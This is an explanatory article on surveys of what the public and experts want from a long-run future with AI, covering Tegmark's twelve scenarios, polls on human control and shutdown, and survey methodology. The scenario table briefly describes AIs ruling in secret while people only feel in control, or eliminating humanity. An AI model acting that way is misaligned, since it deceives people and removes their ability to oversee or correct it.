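# Which Long-Run Future with AI People Say They Want: Surveys of the Public and of Experts

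## What it means to ask people which future with AI they want

Surveys about the long-run future with AI ask people what relationship humanity should have with machines far more capable than itself. Possible answers include lasting human control, coexistence with AIs, rule by AI, the replacement of humanity by machines, and a world in which nobody builds such machines. Academics, campaign groups, news organisations and AI companies have run surveys that touch on this question. Most concern superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most or all cognitive tasks, though the exact definition varies between questionnaires.

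A respondent can say, without contradicting herself, that superintelligence will probably come, that she would rather it did not, and that she opposes a law to ban it. Expecting superintelligence and opposing a ban do not make her a supporter of it. Much of the trouble in interpreting these surveys comes from confusing the three kinds of answer.

### Forecasts, preferences and policy attitudes

"It will probably come" is a forecast, a judgement of how likely a future is. "I would rather it did not" is a preference, a judgement that one future would be better than another, however likely each is. Her view of the ban is a policy attitude, meaning support for or opposition to an action now. She can oppose a ban without finding superintelligence any more attractive, for example because she thinks that nobody could enforce it, that it would hand the lead to another country, or that her government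 would abuse the powers needed to enforce it.

Many people in real samples expect a development they do not welcome. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. FLI's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 67 per cent expected someone to develop "superhuman AI" and 23 per cent expected something to prevent it. When asked how development ought to go, 64 per cent answered "never" or "only after confirmation that the technology is safe and controllable". Since 67 and 64 add up to 131, at least 31 per cent of the sample must have expected superhuman AI and also given one of those two answers.

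That figure includes 34 per cent who would accept superhuman AI on a condition, and who are therefore not quite in the position of the respondent above. Only 30 per cent said "never". That group is small enough that it need not overlap with the people who expect superhuman AI, although some overlap is very likely. The gap between what people expect and what they want is clearer on speed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), about half of the same respondents expected fast development with minimal safeguards, while 5 per cent wanted development "as quickly as possible".

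People's views on a policy can just as easily differ from their views on the future they want. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that polls on AI regulation, asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. In its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 66 per cent preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more-powerful AI, but 63 per cent preferred the ban to no regulation. So whether a majority "opposes a ban" depends on the alternative, and a voter who prefers mandatory standards to a ban has not endorsed superintelligence.

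Preferences about futures are comparative in the same way. The political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, treat preferences as comparative evaluations that are stable enough to guide decisions but sensitive to context and information. On this view, "I would rather it did not come" is incomplete until we know what she is comparing superintelligence with, for example the world as it is now or a world with very good AI that stops short of superintelligence.

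People often confuse these judgements with a forecast of how good or bad the technology's consequences would be if it came. An older American survey of 2,000 people, with its questionnaire printed in *Appendix B*, kept that forecast separate. The researchers asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. About 34 per cent expected its long-run effect on humanity to be bad, and 27 per cent expected it to be good. Yet supporters of developing it (31 per cent) slightly outnumbered opponents (27 per cent). At least 7 per cent of the sample therefore expected a bad outcome but did not oppose development. Some of them may have thought opposition pointless, but we cannot tell from the questionnaire.

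### What the futures differ on

The median-human threshold in that older survey is much lower than FLI's in 2025, which defined superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. People distinguish between such levels, and in the 2025 poll 17 per cent said that nobody should ever develop "expert-level" AI, while 30 per cent said the same of superhuman AI. Results for one level of capability are therefore poor evidence about another, even where headlines use the same word for both.

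Whether people want superintelligence is only part of the question. If it exists, humans and AIs will have some lasting relationship, here called an arrangement. Arrangements differ in who decides, who has rights, and who exists.

The physicist Max Tegmark described 12 futures in his book *Life 3.0*, and Conn (2017) condensed each to a line or so in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In the "Libertarian Utopia", humans, cyborgs, uploads (minds transferred from brains to computers) and superintelligences live in peace thanks to property rights, which all of them have, and nobody rules everyone. In "Benevolent Dictator", an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people in that society think this is a good thing. The one-line description doesn't say whether the AI itself has any rights.

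The three questions are mostly independent. An AI could make every important decision and have no legal standing. Humans could keep full authority over AIs and still owe them protection, as they do with animals and children. Only the question of who exists constrains the others, because under replacement, where humanity ends and AIs continue in its place, no humans are left to decide anything or hold rights. A respondent who answers "humans should stay in control" has therefore said who should decide, but may have no view on whether it would be wrong to delete a sentient machine.

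### The instruments

Researchers have used five main ways of getting at these views, and they do not all measure the same thing.

The most direct method is the scenario-choice survey, which describes several complete futures and asks which one the respondent prefers. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) did this with his 12 scenarios and also asked simpler questions, such as whether people wanted superintelligence and who should be in control if it arrived. Choosing a whole future makes people consider the parts they dislike as well as the parts they like, but their answers don't show which part drove the choice. Someone who picks the Libertarian Utopia may value property rights or may want to become an upload. Names like "Utopia" and "Dictator" may also sway people, which would be a framing effect (a change in answers caused by how a question is worded rather than by its substance).

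A pair of opposing statements, such as the AI Policy Institute's choice between standards and a ban, is quicker to answer. The format forces respondents to make a trade-off, but only the one the pollster wrote. A respondent who agrees with part of each statement has to pick the one she disagrees with less.

Agree/disagree items don't force respondents to trade one goal off against another. The older survey in *Appendix B* asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this might worsen an arms race. It also asked whether the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even at the cost of some American advantages. Among the 510 people who had read only a short neutral introduction, 49 per cent agreed with the first proposal and 48 or 49 per cent with the second, and fewer than one in six disagreed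 with either. The two views don't contradict each other, but a government with a limited budget and one China policy would learn little from these answers about which to put first.

A conjoint experiment estimates people's priorities from the choices they make. The researcher builds options out of several features, varies the features at random, and has each respondent choose between two options at a time. Because the features are combined at random, the researcher can estimate a feature's effect by comparing how often people chose options with it and options without it. Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of regulatory proposals that differed in their objective (safety or innovation), in who regulates (governments or firms) and in level (national or international). People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones,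 or about 56 per cent of the time compared with 44 if both objectives appeared equally often. The gaps on the other two features were roughly a quarter as large.

The 12-point gap is an average over choices, so it doesn't show that a majority of people favour safety. A minority that always chooses by the objective can produce the same gap as a majority that leans slightly towards safety. Lundgren and Tallberg also measured attitudes to policy rather than preferences about long-run futures. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, came closer to the question of who has rights. They asked 1,163 Americans which of two artificial beings it would be more wrong to harm, and varied 11 features of the beings. A human-like body and prosocial traits, such as expressing emotions and cooperating with people, affected the answers most. But people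 can judge it wrong to harm a being without wanting a society in which such beings have legal rights.

In an open interview, respondents choose which subjects to raise. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the AI company Anthropic had a version of its chatbot Claude interview 80,508 Claude users in December 2025, with questions such as "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then sorted the answers into categories, the most common of which was doing one's job better. Interviews of this kind can turn up wishes that no pollster thought to list, but it is hard to interpret what respondents leave out. Only 6.7 per cent of these users brought up existential risk, a category that included superintelligence and loss of control. When FLI's 2025 poll asked people about the possible extinction of humanity, 66 per cent rated it a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.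 The two populations differ, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the format, but people plainly do not volunteer every worry that they will endorse when asked about it.

### Samples, weights and margins of error

All of these methods use a few thousand people to represent millions. The best way to choose them is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Most of the surveys above instead use opt-in samples of people who volunteered or joined a panel. Some researchers then set quotas. Lundgren and Tallberg, for example, matched their samples to each country's adults on age, gender and education.

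The margin of error for a simple random sample is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of the population that holds a view and *n* is the sample size. In 95 per cent of such samples, the survey figure will fall within this margin of *p*. The margin is widest at *p* = 0.5, and pollsters usually quote this worst case. For 1,004 people it is 1.96 × √(0.25/1004), or about 3.1 percentage points. For a subgroup of 300 it is 5.7.

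Real margins are often wider because pollsters weight their samples. Suppose 1,000 people answer, 800 of them graduates, in a country where graduates are half the population. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.625 of a person and each non-graduate as 2.5. The two groups now have equal influence, but half the result depends on 200 people. The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample with the same precision. A standard approximation is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives 640, and the margin grows from 3.1 to 3.9 points.

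A poll's reported margin of error can also be used to estimate its effective sample size. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters on human control of AI, reported a margin of 4.7 points. Solving 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*) = 0.047 for *n* gives an effective sample of about 430. FLI weighted on demographics, past vote and attention checks that included questions about fictional politicians, which may help explain why the effective sample is so much smaller than the actual one. The same calculation works for the margins reported by the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* and by CBS News (2026) for a poll with YouGov, assuming that weighting explains all of the excess over a simple random sample's margin.

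| Poll | People | Simple margin | Reported margin | Implied effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 | 3.1 | 4.7 | about 430 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 | about 540 |
| CBS News, May 2026 | 2,064 | 2.2 | 2.7 | about 1,320 |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2,000 |

The poll in the last row is probably not the most precise of the four, even though its stated margin of error is the smallest. FLI's pollster weighted that sample too, but the 2.2 points are the textbook figure for 2,000 people and do not account for the weighting. Weighting does not always change the results much. In the older survey, the weighted and unweighted percentages in *Appendix B* differ by less than one point for the answers about high-level machine intelligence.

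All of these margins cover only the chance involved in drawing a random sample. They leave out any difference between people who answer and people who do not, which a larger sample does not correct. If exactly half of a population wants superintelligence, and those who want it are twice as likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, two thirds of the answers will favour superintelligence, give or take about 3 points with 1,000 respondents and a tenth of a point with a million. Tegmark's 14,866 respondents would have a margin of 0.8 points as a random sample, but they were people who had come across a survey accompanying a book on AI and chose to take it. Weighting by age or education would not correct for this, because they took part out of interest in the subject, and no census records how many people share that interest.

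Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its own study. Its interviewees were active users who already found Claude worth using, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. Two thirds of them were positive about AI, with no country below 60 per cent. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 56 per cent of likely American voters were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI. The questions differ, but Anthropic conducted 80,508 interviews, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the contrast.

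Relying on volunteers is less of a problem in an experiment. Ladak and colleagues assigned features to artificial beings at random, and the same volunteers judged both of any two descriptions, so a difference in their judgments could not come from who had signed up. This shows the effect exists within the sample, but concluding that it would be equally large among people who never join survey panels requires a further assumption.

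## Surveys that ask people to choose among whole futures

The 12 futures in Tegmark's survey come from chapter 5 of *Life 3.0*, "Aftermath: The Next 10,000 Years". For many of them, Tegmark wrote speculative fiction showing the advantages and drawbacks of living there. The study-guide publisher SuperSummary notes that he never names a favourite. Tegmark is a co-founder and the president of FLI, which put the survey on its website in August 2017, the month the book came out.

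On the radio programme Science Friday, Tegmark explained why he wanted people to picture a future before discussing how to get there. When students come to him for career advice, he asks where they want to be in ten years. He would be upset if a student replied that she might be in a cancer ward or run over by a truck, because he thinks that is a terrible way to plan a career. He thinks humanity treats its own future the same way.

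### The twelve scenarios

The table follows the one-line summaries by Conn. "Not stated" marks the points on which she gives no information.

| Scenario | Who decides | Who exists | Does superintelligence exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian Utopia | No single ruler; property rights keep the peace | Humans, cyborgs, uploads, superintelligences | Yes |
| Benevolent Dictator | An AI, openly | Humans and the AI | Yes |
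| Egalitarian Utopia | Not stated; nobody owns property | Humans, cyborgs, uploads | None listed |
| Gatekeeper | Mostly not stated; an AI blocks any rival superintelligence | Humans, cyborgs, helper robots, the AI | Yes |
| Protector God | An AI, in secret, while people feel in control | Humans and the AI | Yes |
| Enslaved God | The humans who confine the AI | Humans and the AI | Yes |
| Conquerors | AI | AI only | Yes |
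| Descendants | AIs, once humans have gone | AIs only | Yes |
| Zookeeper | An AI | The AI and some humans | Yes |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state | Humans | No, the state bans the research |
| Reversion | Not stated | Humans without modern technology | No |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | No humans | No |

Eight of the 12 futures contain superintelligence, and AIs end up in charge in five of those. The Enslaved God is the only future with superintelligence in which humans keep final control, meaning the authority and practical ability to override or shut down AI systems. People who want that combination therefore have one option, which has an unappealing name, and Conn warns that its results may be good or bad depending on who controls the superintelligence.

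### The other questions

In a list of simpler questions on the survey's page, Tegmark first asked when, if ever, AI would outperform humans at all intellectual tasks, and whether that would be a good thing. He then asked whether people wanted superintelligent AI, which he defined as general intelligence far beyond human level, and who should be in control if it arrived. He also asked whether they would want their own AI helper to be conscious or would prefer a "zombie" that could at best pretend to be. The remaining two questions were what a future civilisation should strive for and whether life should spread into the cosmos.

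The question about control assumes that superintelligence already exists, so people who would rather it never did can still answer it. A vote for the Enslaved God combines two views, that superintelligence should exist and that humans should control any that does. Together, this question and the one about wanting superintelligence separate these views.

The question about the helper is harder to use. It touches on moral standing, since many people think a conscious being has interests that others must respect, but it asks only what the owner would like. One person might turn down a conscious helper because she finds the idea frightening, and another because she would feel guilty about giving it orders. The second person takes the machine's possible interests seriously, but both give the same answer.

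### Who answered, and what they answered

FLI recruited respondents through the publicity for *Life 3.0*. *August, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2017) invited FLI's subscribers to take the survey. It also carried interviews with Tegmark and an excerpt from the book in which he argued that the real risk from highly capable AI is competence rather than malice. Some respondents will therefore have read one side's case shortly before they answered. The survey's page also showed the results so far next to the invitation to take part, so visitors could see how others had voted before they voted.

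The 14,866 people were only the first to respond, and Tegmark promised regular updates. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) says the survey "drew" over 50,000 people, but does not distinguish those who filled it in from those who only visited.

Whichever number is right, the 0.8-point margin of error for a random sample of 14,866 does not apply to volunteers, and a small difference in willingness to answer would produce an error that large. If exactly half of the public wanted superintelligence, and those people were 3.3 per cent more likely than everyone else to take the survey, 50.8 per cent of the answers would favour superintelligence. The real difference could be many times larger among people who follow news about a book on AI, and it could run in either direction, because the subject attracts both enthusiasts and people who fear it.

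FLI published the results as charts, and neither Tegmark's accompanying text, Kumar, nor FLI's annual report gives percentages. These written accounts therefore don't show which of the 12 futures ranked first or what share of respondents wanted superintelligence. Even exact percentages would not tell us what the public wants, because of how FLI recruited respondents. The survey is still useful as an example of the method, since the difficulties with the list of futures would remain even with a perfectly representative sample.

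### Why a vote for a scenario is hard to interpret

Each scenario is a bundle of features, and a respondent has to take all of them or none. Consider someone who would like a guaranteed income but wants to keep her house, and who dislikes the idea of living among superintelligences even more than the idea of losing the house. We can score each change relative to today's world:

- guaranteed income: +1
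- no private property: −2
- superintelligence exists: −3
- no modern technology: −4
- a surveillance state: −5

If she cares about nothing else, she scores the Egalitarian Utopia at −1, the Libertarian Utopia at −3, Reversion at −4 and 1984 at −5. She scores the other scenarios with superintelligence no higher than −3, and she does not want humanity to destroy itself. So she votes for the Egalitarian Utopia, and her vote counts as support for a society without private property, even though she opposes one. She also thinks this future is worse than the present, but the list has no scenario in which the present continues. It also doesn't include today's world with a guaranteed income added, which she would score at +1.

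Someone who wants to abolish property and someone who wants to keep it might vote for the same future, and the vote total would not show that they disagree. Comparing totals across scenarios would not help, because only one of the 12 scenarios abolishes property, and it also differs from each of the others in several other ways. A conjoint experiment could measure preferences for each feature separately.

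There is a serious argument for bundles, though, because the features of a real future depend on one another and some combinations may be impossible. For instance, a ban on certain kinds of AI research might be unenforceable without intrusive surveillance, and it would then be misleading to offer people the ban alone. On this view, 1984 is a fair option because it includes the surveillance that the ban would require.

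This argument depends on whether preventing superintelligence would require such sacrifices, and people who study AI policy disagree about that. Perhaps governments could prevent it by controlling the supply of specialised chips, with little effect on anyone's private life. The list offers 1984 and Reversion as the two ways of deliberately preventing superintelligence, so it assumes that the sacrifices are necessary. It will serve many people poorly. Of the 30 per cent who answered "never" to superhuman AI in FLI's 2025 poll, presumably few wanted a police state or an Amish way of life. On the 2017 list they would have had to choose one of those, give up private property, or let an AI gatekeeper prevent superintelligence and accept an end to technological progress.

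Conn also says in some summaries how people will feel about the outcome, which makes preferences harder to interpret. In the Benevolent Dictator, most people view the AI's rule as a good thing, while in the Zookeeper, the surviving humans feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. An AI has power over humans in both, so a preference for the first might reflect a view about strict but well-meant rules, or only the fact that people in it are content.

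The same problem affects the two scenarios in which AIs take humanity's place. In the Conquerors, the AI gets rid of us because it sees us as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. In the Descendants, humans get a "graceful exit" and come to see the AIs as worthy successors, much as parents feel proud of a child who surpasses them. A respondent who prefers the Descendants to the Conquerors may only be preferring a gentle end to a violent one, without endorsing replacement.

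Feelings may still belong in the descriptions, because whether people accept an AI's power over them seems relevant to whether the arrangement is a good one. Most of us would judge a human government partly on that basis. But people might approve of an AI's rule because they have examined it and could end it if they changed their minds, or because the AI has shaped their opinions. In the Protector God scenario, for example, the AI preserves our *feeling* of control over our own destiny and hides so well that many people doubt it exists. Respondents can't give a settled judgement on such a future without knowing how people came to feel as they do, and a one-line summary leaves that out.

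The list also doesn't account for feasibility. This is reasonable for a survey of preferences, and it fits Tegmark's careers advice, in which the student first says where she wants to be and then discusses the obstacles. It becomes a problem when somebody uses the answers to decide what to attempt. Suppose a respondent rates the Enslaved God at 100, the Egalitarian Utopia at 70 and the Conquerors at 0, and so votes for the Enslaved God. Suppose also that an attempt to confine a superintelligence would produce the Enslaved God with probability *p* and the Conquerors otherwise. The attempt is worth 100*p* to her on average. If the Egalitarian Utopia were available for certain, she should support the attempt only if *p* is above 0.7. Her vote is the same whether she thinks *p* is 0.99 or 0.01, so a government can't learn from it whether she would want anyone to try.

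People's answers may also depend on the time scale. Tegmark presents the scenarios as possibilities for the coming millennia, and a person may accept replacement by machines in the year 8000 much more calmly than within her children's lifetime. Many people no longer think of superintelligence as remote. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 49 per cent of respondents expected superhuman AI within five years. That poll was about how development should proceed, not which whole future people would choose, so it is not a substitute for an updated version of the 2017 survey.

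Two more problems are the pull of the scenarios' names and the counting of votes, which similar scenarios can split between them.

### Other ways to make the list

Whoever writes a survey's list of futures decides which ones respondents can choose. One independent researcher, planning a survey about the world people want in roughly 50 years, tried to reduce this power by asking others to submit the goals and fears it would cover. The researcher thought some of these were incompatible and wanted respondents to weigh them against one another. For example, it might be impossible to have rapid technological progress, strong privacy and safety from catastrophe all at once, so people would have to say which they would give up. The same trade-off underlies 1984, but this survey would have asked about it directly rather than through a scenario. The call for submissions described a plan and reported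 no answers.

Collecting ideas from others can still produce an unbalanced list. The researcher deliberately approached groups with controversial or unusual opinions about utopia, which helps find options that a single author would miss but is a poor way to find ordinary ones, such as a world much like the present with better medicine.

*Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, from the futurist group Transpolitica, took a different approach and let participants respond to one another. The futurist David Wood compiled a long questionnaire on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here a system that at least matches human reasoning in every domain that interests people. Anyone who believed they had good insights could take part. The organisers published selected comments alongside the questions, and participants could revise their answers after reading them. Researchers call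 this a Delphi survey. It aims to find where a group can agree and to clarify what divides it where it cannot.

Transpolitica states that the exercise was not an opinion poll, even of experts. The organisers picked comments for their quality, so a view that one person argued well could be more prominent than one that a hundred people ticked without comment. That suits a search for good arguments, but readers can't judge how popular a view was from its prominence on the page.

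Many of the questions also asked for forecasts rather than preferences. One asked for the probability that an incident involving AI would rapidly kill at least a billion people within ten years of AGI's creation, and offered ten answers from "over 90%" to "absolutely zero".

A second round, Transpolitica's *Anticipating AI-30* (2023), came closer to the relationship between humans and superintelligence. The organisers asked when a highly intelligent, autonomous AI would wholeheartedly help humanity to flourish, and when it would become indifferent or hostile. The 11 possible answers included:

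- that superintelligence will automatically lead to "superbenevolence"
- that market forces will ensure it
- that an AI which people raise like a well-adjusted child will form deep bonds of respect for humanity
- that any such bond may fail, as when a wild animal turns on the people who reared it
- that the AI's moral choices are beyond our imagination

These are forecasts too, and someone who expects a well-raised AI to be kind might still refuse to live under its rule.

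The comments are more informative than the options because they show people struggling with the list. A participant named Neil told Transpolitica that a superintelligence's moral choices were beyond our imagination but that its upbringing would influence them, and he asked for a combination of the two answers. He also rejected the comparison with wild animals, because animals evolved over millions of years whereas humans design AI from scratch. Another participant, Tony Czarnecki, brought up an unlisted arrangement in which people control a superintelligence through devices connected to their brains and so extend their own abilities. A scenario-choice survey without room for comments would have recorded only one answer from Neil and would not have recorded Czarnecki's idea.

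### Interviews without a list of futures

Anthropic's interviewer asked each participant a set list of questions and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers, but it didn't offer them futures to choose from. Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its Claude website to take part over one week, and participants came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages. Anthropic believes this was the largest qualitative study ever. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* calls the claim plausible and compares the study with the USC Shoah Foundation's archive, which holds roughly 52,000 to 59,000 testimonies about genocide.

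In this study the list came after the answers. Claude assigned each person's main wish to one of nine categories:

| What people most wanted from AI | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8 |
| Personal transformation | 13.7 |
| Life management | 13.5 |
| Time freedom | 11.1 |
| Financial independence | 9.7 |
| Societal transformation | 9.4 |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7 |
| Learning and growth | 8.4 |
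| Creative expression | 5.6 |

Eight of the nine categories are mainly about the respondent's own life and work, and together they account for 89.5 per cent of the interviews. People in the ninth, societal transformation, often talked about health care and, less often, education. No category corresponds to human control, coexistence, rule by AI or a world without superintelligence.

These people may still have had views on such matters. The magic-wand question was about what AI would do "for you", which casts AI as a helper and concerns the respondent's own life, so someone who most wanted humans to stay in charge would have had to change the subject to say so. Tegmark's respondents, by contrast, had to consider the fate of civilisation even if they had never thought about it before. Each format encourages the answers it makes easy to give, and neither shows how much weight people would give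 the long-run future unprompted.

Respondents expressed views about power later in the interviews, when asked whether AI could develop in ways contrary to their visions or values. They raised 2.3 distinct concerns on average, and Anthropic counted all of them. Human autonomy and agency came up in 21.9 per cent of interviews, and weak laws or oversight in 14.7 per cent. Concern that AI is too restricted (11.7 per cent) was more common than concern about existential risk (6.7 per cent), perhaps because the respondents use a chatbot and run into its refusals.

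The autonomy figure is the study's closest measure of a preference for human control, but it too bundles separate concerns, namely AI making decisions without oversight, humans becoming passive, and pressure on people to adopt AI. An employee who resents having to use a chatbot at work may have no opinion about whether a superintelligence should govern. With open questions, respondents don't have to choose between bundles written by someone else, but analysts still have to group the answers before counting them, and readers who see only the totals can't separate them again.

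Interviews have a clear advantage over a single vote because the interviewer can ask why. Many people first said that they wanted to be more productive, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they often talked about life outside work. For example, someone who wanted to automate email might want more time with family. A questionnaire with "productivity" on its list would have recorded that answer without the reason behind it. Similarly, an interviewer could ask someone who chose the Egalitarian Utopia whether the income, the absence of property or the absence of superintelligence appealed to her.

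Interviews can also show that a person likes and fears the same thing. Anthropic found that people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to worry about becoming dependent on it. The interview design may explain part of this link, because the interviewer asked for concerns that ran against the vision people had just described. Anthropic replies that the link between hope and fear should then have been about equally strong on every subject, but it was much weaker on some than on others. This reply is only partly convincing, since the same question could easily draw out more worries about emotional support, where the danger is obvious, than about earning money. But even if the question strengthened the link, the worries may be real, and a person who votes for a future with AI companions can't express them through that vote.

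## Whether humans or AI should have the final say

Many pollsters ask about a single feature of the future instead of a whole scenario that bundles several, such as who should have the last word when people and machines disagree. In several American polls, about four fifths of respondents want humans to have the last word. In another, 41 per cent of younger voters backed a proposal to give an AI authority over most public policy. These results may be compatible, because "control" covers several things, and a person can want some of them without the others.

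### What final human control consists of

People have final control over an AI system when they understand what it is doing well enough to judge it, can override its decisions, can shut it down, and choose which decisions to hand to it.

Having one part of the final say doesn't guarantee having the others. A train passenger can pull the emergency brake but can't choose the route. A hospital manager may be able to overrule the software that schedules operations, but not to switch it off without cancelling a week of surgery. And a minister who can override an AI but doesn't understand its reasons won't know when she should. This problem would be worst with superintelligence, which might decide for reasons that no human could follow.

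People can delegate decisions to an AI and still have the final say, as long as they can take back the power to decide. Many governments, for example, let an independent central bank set interest rates, but the legislature can end the arrangement by passing a law. In a permanent transfer of authority, humans give up either the right or the practical ability to take that power back.

The law alone doesn't determine whether a transfer of power to AI is reversible or permanent. Suppose an AI ran a country's courts, taxes and power grid for 40 years under a statute that let parliament dismiss it at any time. If by then no living official knew how to do the work, parliament would still have the legal right to dismiss the AI but would no longer be able to, even though nobody had decided to make the transfer permanent.

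Someone can favour extensive government by AI and still insist on human control if they imagine that voters could end the arrangement. Pollsters rarely tell respondents whether voters would have that power.

### Polls on keeping humans in control

The best sample comes from the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago. It interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said this, although Democrats were much more likely to think AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing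 too fast*, 2026).

Approval of human control is therefore broad, but respondents could rate every goal on the list very important. About as many rated protecting workers that highly, and about half rated promoting innovation that highly. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, voters had to choose whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control worried them more, and they leaned towards economic disruption. Respondents may also have understood "human control" differently, with one picturing superintelligence and another a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice.

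The Future of Life Institute asked a more specific question in its February 2026 poll of likely voters. The questionnaire, printed in the institute's *AI Principles* (2026), gave respondents two statements to choose between. Statement A begins "AI must stay under human control" and adds that people choose what to delegate, know what the system is doing and can stop it. Statement B begins "AI should run with more independence because speed and scale matter". It says that mandatory oversight slows progress and that safety should come from good engineering, monitoring and quick fixes. Statement A was preferred by 77 per cent of respondents and Statement B by 11 per cent, while 12 per cent were unsure.

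Statement A contains all four parts of final control, so the result doesn't show which of them people care about. It also says that builders should be honest about what their AI can do, so someone with no view on control could choose A for that reason. Statement B doesn't propose that AI should have the final say. An AI could run with more independence and still have an off-switch, so the 11 per cent don't necessarily support rule by AI.

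The same respondents then rated principles one at a time, and these ratings come closer to the individual parts:

| What the principle requires | Agree (%) | Not sure (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays in control and chooses how and whether to delegate | 83 | 14 | 4 |
| Humans have the authority and capacity to understand, guide, limit and override AI | 85 | 13 | 2 |
| Human operators can promptly shut down powerful AI | 83 | 14 | 3 |
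| Developers do not build AI that can resist shutdown, copy itself, improve itself autonomously or control weapons of mass destruction | 76 | 18 | 6 |

Hardly anyone objected to humans being able to override AI or shut it down. The table has no separate row for understanding AI's reasoning because FLI put it in the same sentence as override, so we don't know how many people would accept an AI whose reasoning nobody could follow if it had a reliable off-switch. That is unfortunate because people may face this choice with superintelligence.

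The ratings are probably somewhat inflated. Each principle appeared under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", so respondents could see what they would be rejecting if they disagreed, and with no counterargument. Respondents had also just read six pairs of opposing statements in which statement A was always the more cautious one. Still, it is hard to believe that a neutral heading would raise disagreement with the shutdown principle from 3 per cent to anything near a majority.

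### Would people let a better decision-maker decide?

The best argument for letting an AI have the final say is that it might decide better than we do. FLI's Statement B mentions only speed and scale, not better decisions. Quinnipiac University (2026) put the argument to Americans by asking what they would want to rely on if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Even then, 81 per cent would want an AI and a human together, 14 per cent a human alone and 3 per cent the AI alone.

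Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, takes this as a sign of distrust in AI. He may be right, but "together" doesn't specify whose reading counts when the two disagree. If the doctor always overruled the AI, the pair would be only as accurate as she is, but if she just corrected its occasional mistakes, they would be more accurate than the AI alone. Someone who cared only about getting the right diagnosis could reasonably choose the combination, so the 81 per cent may not all value human control for its own sake.

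Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (February 2026) reported a poll for a technology think tank in which 79 per cent of Americans said that a human should *always* make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 75 per cent said that AI was not *yet* reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. We can't tell from these percentages how many people would keep a human in charge however reliable AI became, and how many object mainly to its unreliability and might change their minds if it improved.

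The pattern is similar for civilian decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey that asked 5,154 adults about five decisions: whom to hire, who gets a loan, who gets into college, which prisoners get parole and whose medical procedure comes first. For each decision, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI decide without human supervision, and between 45 and 54 per cent would rule AI out altogether. More respondents accepted AI as an assistant than as an unsupervised decision-maker, with 34 per cent accepting it in hiring and 26 per cent in parole.

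The sample was opt-in with quotas, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. A low opinion of AI does not fully explain it either, since 46 per cent of respondents expressed confidence in AI to act in the public interest. So for each of the five decisions, at least 36 per cent of the sample had this confidence but still would not let AI decide alone. Perhaps they think that good intentions do not prevent mistakes, or they want a person they could appeal to.

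These findings do not mean that people reject delegating to AI. Pew Research Center (2025) found that most Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, but most were also open to letting it help with day-to-day tasks. Someone who lets an AI plan her week but can ignore the plan has given up almost no control. However, Pew asked about personal control, and a country could have firm collective control over its AI systems while individuals had no way to avoid them.

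### FLI's headline result

FLI gives most prominence to another figure from the February poll, 80 per cent to 10, which it presents as support for keeping humans in charge. The figure comes from a pair of statements that each combine several positions, much like Tegmark's futures. Statement A says that humans must stay in charge, but also that society should stop AI from concentrating power, protect children and relationships from manipulation, give people strong rights over their data and hold companies liable for harm. Statement B favours speed, light regulation, narrow liability and letting markets decide.

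A mother who would happily let a wise AI govern the country, but who wants chatbot makers to pay if they harm her children, has a good reason to choose A and none to choose B. Someone who wants humans to have the final say but thinks lawsuits and regulation are ruining the economy might choose B.

Some people in FLI's survey chose the bundle without having chosen every aim in it separately. Earlier in the questionnaire, 69 per cent chose the statement against concentrating AI in a few hands over a rival statement. Since 80 per cent chose the bundle, which includes that aim, at least 11 per cent of the sample chose the bundle but not the separate statement. For human control, which 77 per cent chose by itself, the figure is at least 3 per cent. The 77 per cent is therefore a better, though still imperfect, measure of support for human control than the 80 per cent.

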